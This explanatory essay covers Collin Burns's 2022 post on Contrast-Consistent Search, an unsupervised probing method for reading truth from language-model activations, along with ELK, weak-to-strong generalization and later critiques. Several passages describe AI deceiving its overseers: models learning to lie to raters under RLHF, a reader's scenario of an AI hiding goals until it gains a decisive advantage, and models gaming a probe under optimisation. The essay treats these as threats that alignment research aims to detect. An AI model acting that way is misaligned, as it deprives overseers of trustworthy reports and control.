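# Collin Burns's 2022 post on how Discovering Latent Knowledge fits into an alignment scheme

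## The problem Burns set and how he made it testable

In December 2022 Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley working with Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein, published a post titled *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The post accompanies a technical paper from the same month. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to answer yes-or-no questions by reading a language model's internal state. In the post, Burns explains why such a method might matter for systems far more capable than those of 2022. He argues that experiments on present models can provide evidence about superhuman ones, provided that the method being tested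 needs no human judgements of truth.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can record the activations and train a probe on them, which is a small classifier that detects some property of the input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If a probe can sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the activations contain information about tone, regardless of what the model would write next. Probes usually learn from labels that people supply, which makes the method supervised. Burns wanted a method that was unsupervised in a strict sense, using neither human labels of what is true nor the model's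 own answers.

### Why honesty

Burns would feel "pretty optimistic about alignment" if researchers could make models robustly honest with a method that kept working for superhuman systems. In an interview about the paper, he explained that every alignment failure that really frightens him involves an AI system deceiving people at some point. People could ask a reliably honest system whether it meant to do anything dangerous, and stop it if it said yes. He thought this mostly sufficient, though he added that much depends on what one means by honesty and alignment.

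A reader of the interview pointed out that a capable enough AI might deceive others by first deceiving itself, as people often do. It could sincerely pursue its operators' goals while a part of it that the rest couldn't access waited for a decisive advantage and then swapped in other goals. If asked beforehand, the AI would truthfully deny any bad intention. The scenario requires very precise self-modification, as the reader admitted, so it weakens Burns's premise but doesn't overturn it.

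Burns prefers the word “honest” to “truthful” because he wants to recover what a model believes, which does not require anyone to specify the truth from outside. His practical test is whether it would be fine to act as though the model's reports were true, and he does not defend a philosophical theory of belief here.

Burns imagines GPT-n, a later language model that knows much more than people do. Suppose someone trains it to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it becomes good at predicting articles from the future. It must then have, in some form, a better understanding of the world than any person has. But it would still output only a guess at what a journalist would write, and Burns thought that nobody knew, even in principle, how to access the understanding itself. He assumes that GPT-n does not try to obscure its activations. The model may still write falsehoods,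 but it does not disguise the internal evidence that a probe could use to detect them. This is a real restriction, because Burns cared about honesty out of concern about deception.

### Where human feedback gives out

In 2022, the standard way to steer language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. With GPT-n they would often be unable to, and Burns sees two ways the training could go wrong. Developers might restrict the model to claims that people can assess, but it would then lose much of its value and fall behind less careful competitors. Or they might let it make claims that people assess wrongly, which would teach it to say false things that look right.

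In the companion paper, Burns and colleagues describe the same problem in other kinds of training. A model trained to imitate human text picks up common misconceptions, and a chatbot trained to hold people's attention may learn to say things that are compelling but false. Because the problem comes from the training objective, they do not expect larger models to fix it, and it could get worse as models become more capable. If raters punish bad behaviour, a capable model can benefit from lying about its behaviour, and would then be learning to deceive the people who are supposed to judge its truthfulness.

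### The worst case and the average case

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had set out this problem a year earlier. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. The paper's example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault, and it contains a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show if a proposed sequence of actions is carried out. People watch the forecast and approve plans that appear to end well. However, a plan can end with a diamond on screen because a thief has tampered with the camera, not because the diamond is safe. To forecast the footage correctly in that case, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so it has information that the people watching lack.

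One could train a further component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple scenes in which people are sure what happened. But very different reporters would pass this training. A “direct translator” puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a “human simulator” reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers on the training scenes and differ only where the camera fools people, which is where an honest answer matters. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. *ARC's first technical report*, in which the Alignment Research Center announced this work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

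Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a conceivable case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject a strategy if it has even one plausible failure, however unlikely, because a strategy that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also think that working through simplified cases on paper allows faster progress than experimenting on messy real systems.

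Burns keeps the problem that Christiano and colleagues set but doesn't require a solution to work in the worst case. He is willing to rely on helpful internal structure that trained networks often have but no theorem guarantees, and he suspects that a solution may have to. One reader of the post regretted this, arguing that a method that depends on incidental regularities will probably not stand up to optimisation. If developers train a model to get good verdicts from a probe, the model may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming honest. Burns agreed that his proposal as stated would fail under that kind of pressure, but replied that the smaller problem still contains a large part of the difficulty, and that a probe nobody trains against could already give people something like a trustworthy superhuman oracle. His reply holds as long as developers only read the probe, but it doesn't cover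 the use that Christiano and colleagues care about, where an AI searches for plans that score well.

### How he chose the experiment

Burns was dissatisfied with both theoretical and experimental work on alignment. Much of the theory seemed to him either intractable or based on assumptions that nobody could check. Experiments provided feedback from real systems, but he worried that much of this work dealt only with models that people could supervise and would not carry over to superhuman ones. He wanted an experiment that he could run on existing models and that would still be informative about GPT-n.

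GPT-3, which Burns uses to represent the models of his time, was at most about as capable as people, so human feedback was more or less enough to align it. It would not be enough for a future GPT-n. Burns considers this the biggest difference between the two for alignment, and concludes that the main technical task is to find methods that generalise to settings people cannot supervise. Such methods are hard to test, because people cannot check the results in those settings either.

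Burns looks for a method that never uses human judgements of truth, so nothing in it has to change when questions become too hard for humans to judge. Researchers can therefore test it on questions they can answer themselves, such as whether cats are mammals, and use their answers only to score the results. Success on these questions is some evidence that the method will work on harder ones. A supervised method's success is much weaker evidence, because it relies on human judgements that won't be available for the harder questions. Burns concludes that, other things being equal, unsupervised methods are more likely to scale.

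In the interview, Burns said more generally that the problem researchers study today should be “as analogous as possible” to the one future systems will pose. Human feedback was the most obvious difference, so he removed it. The companion paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works without human feedback by using contrast pairs. Each pair is one question written out twice, once answered “Yes” and once “No”. A probe learns to give the two versions opposite and confident truth values without being told which is right.

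Burns does not count asking the model as unsupervised, even though nobody labelled the text it learned from. People wrote that text, and the model's answers essentially predict what people would say, including their mistakes. This is why he and his co-authors used neither labels nor model outputs.

A more serious caveat is that a probe could do well on every question people can grade and still be detecting human opinion. Burns guesses that present models contain a “truth-like” feature, a property of the activations that behaves consistently as truth would, and that it corresponds very roughly to what a human would say is true. A superhuman model might also contain a feature for what the model itself takes to be true, which is the one he wants to find. Leaving out the labels does not close this gap between present and future models.

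Paul Christiano questioned the same point in a long reply to the post. He liked the idea of methods for which human level is not a special threshold, but thought it may well be one for language models, since they learn from text written at that level. He also doubted that the absence of labels mattered. If a model represents truth simply enough, he argued, a well-regularised supervised probe should find it too, so the core question is how simple the representation is. In his view, labels could only make a method more likely to work, though a method that fails without them has probably overfitted. He therefore saw validation as the main use of unsupervised methods, and Burns basically agreed. This weakens the contrast Burns drew with supervised methods but not his argument about evidence, since he was looking for a way to check whether a method will carry over.

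### The same criterion without CCS

Burns's next project kept the criterion and gave up the ban on labels. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built an imitation of the future problem: a small model plays the human supervisor and a much larger one plays the superhuman system. They train the small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, errors and all. They then fine-tune the large model on those labels, which means that they train it further on them. For comparison they also fine-tune the large model on correct answers, and its score sets the ceiling. Success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

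performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. Copying corresponds to the human simulator in ELK, and the experimenters can measure it here because they have the correct answers and the supervisor doesn't.

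The team used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The team then added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were near in size. Recovery was poorest in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, and students usually recovered about 10%. Because RLHF depends on such reward models, Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably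 scale poorly to superhuman systems without further work.

They acknowledged that their setup differed from people supervising a superhuman model in two ways, both of which could make the results too optimistic. First, a superhuman model that has read a great deal of human text will be very good at predicting human errors, whereas GPT-4 had no particular training in the errors of small models. Larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging but may not hold when the supervisors are people. Second, GPT-4 had read human-level answers to many of the test questions, at least indirectly, and knowledge that no person ever wrote down may be harder to draw out. One small experiment with image models gave some evidence against this second concern, since the student had seen no labels during its original training and still clearly outperformed its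 supervisor. They also suggested checking the analogy by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

Work on this set-up continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the set-up's main limits to the weak model and the training objective. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between two small models, although one of their methods brought no significant gain at production scale. Two human researchers had recovered 23% on the same task, so models now surpass people at some kinds of research, which is part of what Burns described as the future.

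## Contrast-Consistent Search and what it showed

Burns tries to read what a model takes to be true from its unlabelled activations, a task he compares to mind reading. He admits that this sounds close to impossible, but gives three intuitions for why it might work.

The first is that truth helps with predicting text. Neural networks tend to learn features that are useful for their training task. Image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to detect tone, because the tone of a passage helps to predict what comes next. Likewise, a passage full of true statements will probably continue with more of them, so a model that tracks whether a passage is accurate should predict better.

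Burns also expects such a feature to have a simple form. The activations for one input form a point in a high-dimensional space, and researchers have often found that a meaningful property corresponds to a direction in that space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If truth also has a direction, a linear probe can detect it.

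Burns relies on logic to find the right direction without labels. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and few other properties of a text behave this way. Adding "not" to a true sentence about football makes it false, but it is still about football. One can therefore search for a direction that gives statements and their negations opposite values. A direction that tracks truth would pass this test, but so would one that tracks the opinions of any consistent speaker.

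### From clustering to consistency

Burns described how the project developed in reply to a reader's question under the post. He first thought about the problem until he had a strong intuition that something like this should be possible. His first experiments showed no signal for a while because he had to get a number of details right. Eventually a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, began to work some of the time.

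Burns and colleagues call the more reliable version of this method CRC-TPC, for contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component. For each contrast pair, it subtracts the activations of one half from those of the other. The halves are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so the differences should vary mainly with which half is true. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, and the method sorts the questions into two groups by whether their differences fall above or below zero along that direction.

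Burns had two reasons to look beyond PCA. The useful direction was often among the top two principal components without being the first. PCA also relies on variance, which seemed odd because variance need not matter to the network. Doubling all the values along some direction and halving the weights that later layers apply to them would leave the network's behavior unchanged, but it could change the result of PCA.

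The next version, CRC-BSS (bimodal salience search), looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps. It minimizes the sum of the variances within each clump divided by the total variance. For the values −5, −4, 4 and 5, this ratio is 0.5 ÷ 20.5, or about 0.02, while for the evenly spread values −3, −1, 1 and 3, it is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. Multiplying every value by ten changes neither ratio, so this version avoids the problem with scale.

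This worked better, but Burns came to think that clustering was the wrong way to look at the problem. He reinterpreted the earlier methods as searches for a direction that satisfies consistency, and another round of experiments led him to CCS, which trains for consistency directly. Consistency leads the paper's argument, but it became a training objective only at the end of the project, when clustering already worked.

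Burns and Haotian Ye of Peking University contributed equally to the paper, and Klein and Steinhardt are its other authors. In the post, Burns thanks Steinhardt, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for helpful discussions. The paper credits Jared Kaplan with experiment suggestions and resources early on.

### How CCS works

CCS starts from a set of yes-or-no questions without answers. It turns each one into a contrast pair, such as “Are cats mammals? Yes” and “Are cats mammals? No”. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so for a film review the pair might end in “positive” and “negative”. The researchers run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last word, usually from the last layer.

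The two versions differ in their final word, “Yes” or “No”, and in whether they are true. A probe could easily satisfy the consistency test by detecting the final word. To prevent this, CCS normalises the activations. It subtracts the average activation of all the “Yes” versions from each of them, then does the same separately for the “No” versions. If one activation is around 10 whenever the text ends in “Yes” and around 2 whenever it ends in “No”, normalisation centres both groups on zero, which removes the average gap between them.

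A linear probe, with a sigmoid function as its last step, then turns the normalised activations of each version into a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the version is true. If x+ is the “Yes” version and x− the “No” version, training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

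confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe give every statement a probability of 0.5, which is useless. The confidence loss discourages this by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities. It would also fail alone, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.

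Suppose the probe gives the “Yes” version 0.9 and the “No” version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives both versions 0.5 has a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25, so training favours the first probe. To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of “Yes”. Here they are 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which average to 0.85, so the answer is “Yes”. The researchers train the probe from ten random starting points, keep the run with the lowest loss, and leave the language model unchanged.

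The loss is 0.01 whether a probe gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups with opposite truth values, but nothing in its training identifies which group is true.

Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by scoring both on the test questions and reporting the better score. A probe that is right 30% of the time under one reading is right 70% of the time under the other, so the reported score can never fall below 50%. They also describe a method that needs no labels, but they did not use it. If two statements land in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. If the model can evaluate such combinations, the group that the joint statement falls into is the false one.

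The choice uses only one bit of information per test set, but that bit comes from the correct answers. It would raise the accuracy of a classifier that guessed at random on 400 test questions by about two percentage points on average. It could raise accuracy far more for a probe that had found a real but irrelevant pattern, since such a probe can be consistently wrong.

### The 2022 experiments

The team tested six language models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews, identifying the topic of news articles, choosing the right ending for a story and answering questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them without labels and tested on the rest. They used about nine wordings of the prompt per dataset.

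The main comparison was with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model is right when simply asked, with no worked examples in the prompt. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the team calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until both answers came up equally often. They also trained an ordinary probe with the correct labels, as a ceiling. Averaged over datasets and wordings, the accuracies in per cent were:

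| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The sixth model, T0, scored 90.5% zero-shot and 77.6% with CCS. The team left it out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

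The four-point gain in the means is too large to be sampling noise, but it is uneven. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points. The two models that gained most, T5 and GPT-J, were also the two that did worst when asked directly. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording than calibrated zero-shot, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points versus 6.1.

Christiano drew more cautious conclusions from these numbers than Burns did. He was not surprised that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers, because a model that is about to give an answer will probably represent something close to that answer in its activations. He therefore cared more about the gain over zero-shot, which he estimated at about half the distance to the labelled probe. The averages give a smaller share, roughly a quarter of the distance from calibrated zero-shot and 40% from the uncalibrated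 figure of 62.8%. He added that the labelled probe's accuracy is hard to interpret as a ceiling, since a probe may also learn from the labels what the task is. Burns replied that he had expected to need labels to find such a feature at all.

Burns and colleagues ran several more tests to see whether CCS merely recovered the model's output. In the best known, they put a series of absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that a telescope works using beams that the eye emits. They hoped that a model would imitate the errors and answer wrongly while still representing the right answer. The absurd answers barely affected most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

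It isn't clear that the false answers caused the drop. The results were similar when the team replaced them with correct ones, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual. There was some evidence of imitation, since UnifiedQA gave more probability to numbers after the misleading text, which contains several numerical answers. CCS held up when the team used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. The experiment shows that useful information can remain inside a model when its output gets worse. It doesn't test a model that is trying to deceive, as the paper acknowledges.

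A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence for the point about outputs. The team took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it texts with nothing missing, and moved the word "positive" or "negative" to the middle of the prompt. The model's output at the final word should then carry little information about the label. On Amazon reviews, that output gave 71.6% accuracy, while CCS, which used the activations at the same position, reached 93.7%.

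The probes also transferred between tasks. After training on Amazon reviews alone, CCS averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than when it trained on each dataset separately. This makes it unlikely that CCS had only learned quirks of one dataset, such as which label was more often correct. A general truth feature should transfer like this, but a feature for what people would say is true could transfer just as well.

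In the same setting as the main comparison, the two clustering methods from earlier in the project averaged 70.1% and 70.2% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is prominent enough in the activations for quite different methods to find it. Training for consistency therefore added only about one percentage point, and later studies concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

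### Probes against the model's own answer

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) examines the gap between what a model represents and what it answers. The researchers gave a small language model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right on exactly half. But a probe trained on labelled examples of other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

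Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was easy to recover from the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's next-word score for "NO" from its score for "YES" and found that this difference alone had an AUC of 0.887. The difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all of them, so the model always answered "YES". Fitting a single number, the cut-off, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

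The probe's advantage over the output scores also shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 in one with 8 billion. But a probe still recovered the right verdict 63% of the time on the 82 conclusions that a model with 4 billion parameters got wrong. In a second task, about where an ant ends up after a few moves on a grid, the smallest model could only partly work out the answer. The probe reached 0.704 on that task, compared with 0.587 for the output scores.

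Burns and colleagues had already made much the same correction in 2022. Their calibration moves the cut-off until the two answers are equally common, and Villuri and colleagues got the same 81% this way. Without calibration, CCS would have appeared to beat zero-shot by 8.4 points instead of 4, so a little over half of the apparent advantage came from a badly placed cut-off. The newer results suggest the remaining advantage could be small in many settings, although Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

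The two studies do not refute Burns's reason for avoiding outputs, which is that outputs follow what people would say, including their mistakes, because neither study includes questions on which the model's latent knowledge is more accurate than the answer key.

### What Burns claimed and how readers responded

Burns sets out in the post what he thinks the paper does and does not show. He says that it does not show:

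- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer, although he predicts that they will;
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- that anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say;
- that the method can recover superhuman knowledge;
- that it can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive;
- that it is ready for practical use.

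Burns attributes the gaps on superhuman knowledge and deception to a lack of good tests. On practical use, he reports that CCS still sometimes does no better than chance and seems less consistent on models that generate text word by word, for reasons he didn't understand.

Burns claims that one can classify answers as true or false from a model's activations, with surprisingly high accuracy and without human supervision, and that this works in some cases where the model's output is unreliable. He infers that if future models represent their beliefs the way current models represent truth-like features, the method has a chance of finding them. More broadly, he concludes that unsupervised approaches to alignment are powerful and neglected.

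Some early readers wondered what else a probe might pick up. In *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a blogger reports asking Burns about this by email. Burns answered that in practice the method just seemed to work and did not seem to find “weirder features”. The answer satisfied the blogger, who still considered it an open question whether CCS would improve on its scores or be put to productive use.

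Burns and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. It attracted much more attention among alignment researchers than a poster presentation suggests. According to a reader's review under Burns's post, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and usually pessimistic writer on AI risk, called it “Very Dignified Work!”

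The reviewer had expected the method to fail and credits Burns for trying it when others were sceptical. He or she considers the post more nuanced than the paper and praises in particular its lists of what the results do and do not show, which the reviewer finds accurate. The reviewer calls the paper's results “somewhat overstated” and thinks, with hindsight, that CCS in its original form does not look like a promising way to elicit knowledge.

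One of the reviewer's complaints is about choosing the sign on the test data. The paper mentions this in a single sentence but repeatedly describes the method as using no labels. The reviewer points out that the choice guarantees a score of at least chance, which makes it somewhat less surprising than Burns found it that unlabelled activations could beat chance. Relying on other people's checks, the reviewer thought a fairer comparison would lower the headline numbers significantly but the results would generally hold up. That seems right for the claim that CCS finds something related to the correct answers, since its mean accuracy is 71%. Its four-point lead over zero-shot is less certain, because only CCS benefited from the choice of sign.

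Another commenter thought many people had “dramatically overrated” the empirical results, misunderstanding what the team did and why it worked, and expecting the method to succeed in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter considered the ideas in the post good and somewhat original, but thought they had spread much further because of this mistaken impression. Someone replied with other possible reasons for the paper's popularity: it came out soon after the report on eliciting latent knowledge, when research on the inside of models was in fashion, and it gave truth a clear mathematical form. Another person objected that readers had overrated CCS no more than other work that went viral in the same community. The commenter accepted this, but thought the misconceptions had lasted longer in this case, probably because the ideas behind the method had held up.

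## Farquhar et al. on whether the method finds knowledge

A team of Google researchers hoped to use CCS to detect deception by comparing what a probe finds inside a model with what the model states. After a lot of work they became pessimistic, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They argue that CCS and similar methods find whichever feature accounts for the clearest differences among the activations, whether or not it has to do with truth. They support this with five experiments and two theorems about the CCS loss.

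### What the loss allows

Theorem 1 says that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss while answering the questions in any way at all. Take any rule h that labels each question 1 or 0. The rule could be the correct answer, with 1 for "Yes", but it could also be whether the question contains the letter q. Now define a probe by p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Its two penalties are:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

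confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second penalty is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. No probe can do better, since both penalties are squares and can't be negative. CCS averages two estimates to get its answer, and both equal h, so its answers reproduce the rule.

Here are three ways to label four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Arbitrary |
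|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do snakes have legs? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and each has a probe with zero loss. Normalisation prevents a linear probe from answering "Yes" to everything or "No" to everything, but it does not identify the correct labelling among the other fourteen. With twenty questions there are more than a million labellings.

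Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues add a second theorem, which shows that any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the new probe subtracts both of the original's probabilities from 1. A pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which is just as consistent.

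This theorem holds only with a small correction to the loss. The original confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so it is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. Farquhar and colleagues also count closeness to 1, which makes the loss 0.01 for both pairs. They use this symmetric version in all their experiments.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. When there are more activations than training questions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of those questions, but it will work on new questions only if the model represents something that matches the labelling. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a real model would behave as consistently as truth. The theorems don't count the features in a real model, so that argument could still be right, but it is a guess about what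 models contain, and the theorems show that the loss cannot justify it.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on three models. Chinchilla-70B is a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, T5-11B is one of the models from the original CCS paper, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts points into clusters by distance. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

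The first experiment used IMDb film reviews. Each contrast pair consisted of two prompts containing the same review, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The team then added the word "Banana" to the end of both prompts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified sentiment well without the extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

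The results varied between models and datasets. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers on Chinchilla, because these remained more prominent than the random words. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by distractors. The claim about prominence is more informative about CCS than about PCA, for which it is close to a definition because PCA is designed to find variance.

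### How a probe can learn "Banana"

The CCS result looked impossible to Sam Marks, who also studies how models represent truth. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high consistency loss. Rohin Shah, one of the critique's authors, replied on the Alignment Forum that the probe learns a combination of two features. It detects the exclusive-or (XOR) of whether the text ends in "Banana" and whether the label is "negative". An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two parts is true:

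| End of the text | "Banana"? | "negative"? | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | yes | no | 1 |
| negative. Banana | yes | yes | 0 |
| positive. Shed | no | no | 0 |
| negative. Shed | no | yes | 1 |

The two halves of each pair get opposite values, as CCS requires. The probe therefore classifies every Banana review as positive and every Shed review as negative. Normalisation removes the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions. It doesn't remove the exclusive-or, which is true for half of each group and so has the same average in both.

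No weighted sum of two features gives their exclusive-or, so a linear probe can detect it only if the model already encodes it along a separate direction. Shah said the team had seen this encoding in PCA plots, but the plots were not in the paper and he did not remember whether they came from the banana experiment or a similar one. He added that CCS relies on an exclusive-or even when it works as intended. Whether "the sentiment is negative" is true depends on the combination of the review's tone and the label, so it is hard to remove the unwanted combination without removing the useful one.

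Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reports that Shah was right that models encode such combinations without an obvious use for them. Marks had considered this "absolutely bonkers" and ran the experiments to prove Shah wrong. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, with and without "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could detect the exclusive-or of "mentions Alice" and "contains not". It could still do so after Marks hid the negation itself from linear probes by subtracting the averages of the negated and unnegated statements separately.

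This makes Shah's explanation plausible, although Marks tested a different model and trained the probes with labels. The exclusive-or was also less prominent than the features it combined. In Marks's plots, it became visible only from the sixth principal component onwards, while negation and the speaker's name appeared along the first and third. CCS can find such a direction in the banana experiment because normalisation removes a more prominent one and the random words divide the data cleanly.

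### Alice's opinions

The second experiment used an opinion instead of "Banana" and "Shed", which are unlikely to appear in a real dataset. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by a statement that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random, then the question "What do you think?" and one of the two labels as the reply. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. One statement of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it had to be repeated several times for T5-FLAN-XXL before the result was similarly clear.

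This appears to be the failure that Burns worried about, in which a probe detects somebody else's beliefs. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the label. That would be another exclusive-or of simple features of the text, and the model would not need to represent Alice's beliefs. The experiment shows that an irrelevant opinion can mislead the method, but it is weak evidence that probes find the beliefs of simulated people.

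The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt gave worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except that she refused to choose "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice, giving the wrong answer for companies but doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer for companies as well as other topics. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with or without the anti-capitalist prompt, and T5-11B's probes seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company. The clearest evidence that probes can pick up an implied opinion therefore comes only from CCS on Chinchilla.

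Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce Farquhar et al.'s Alice result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes classified the company texts correctly and none consistently tracked Alice's opinion. They suspect that the smaller models represent her implied opinion less clearly than Chinchilla does. The models' own answers did change, with Mistral-7B's zero-shot accuracy on company texts falling from 96% to 39% when Alice was anti-capitalist, while PCA still scored 100%. Burns had hoped for cases like this, where the activations give the right answer but the output doesn't. However, the prompt asked what Alice would say, so the model was answering as Alice rather than making a mistake.

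### Prompts, PCA and the role of consistency

The fourth experiment varied the prompt without adding a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, which tend to elicit common misconceptions, using three prompts. In the default prompt, they asked only whether an answer was true or false. In the second, they added instructions to take each question literally and not to fall for myths, and in the third, they attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. The unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. The differences were less systematic on the T5 models.

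Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt matters and that there is no principled way to choose one without labels. One could object that telling the model to read a question literally changes the question. Laurito and colleagues also found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they repeated the test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements. PCA scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with each of the other two. CCS scored 66% with the default and 73% and 76% with the others. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three. The information was equally available under every prompt, but the unsupervised methods found it less reliably under the default.

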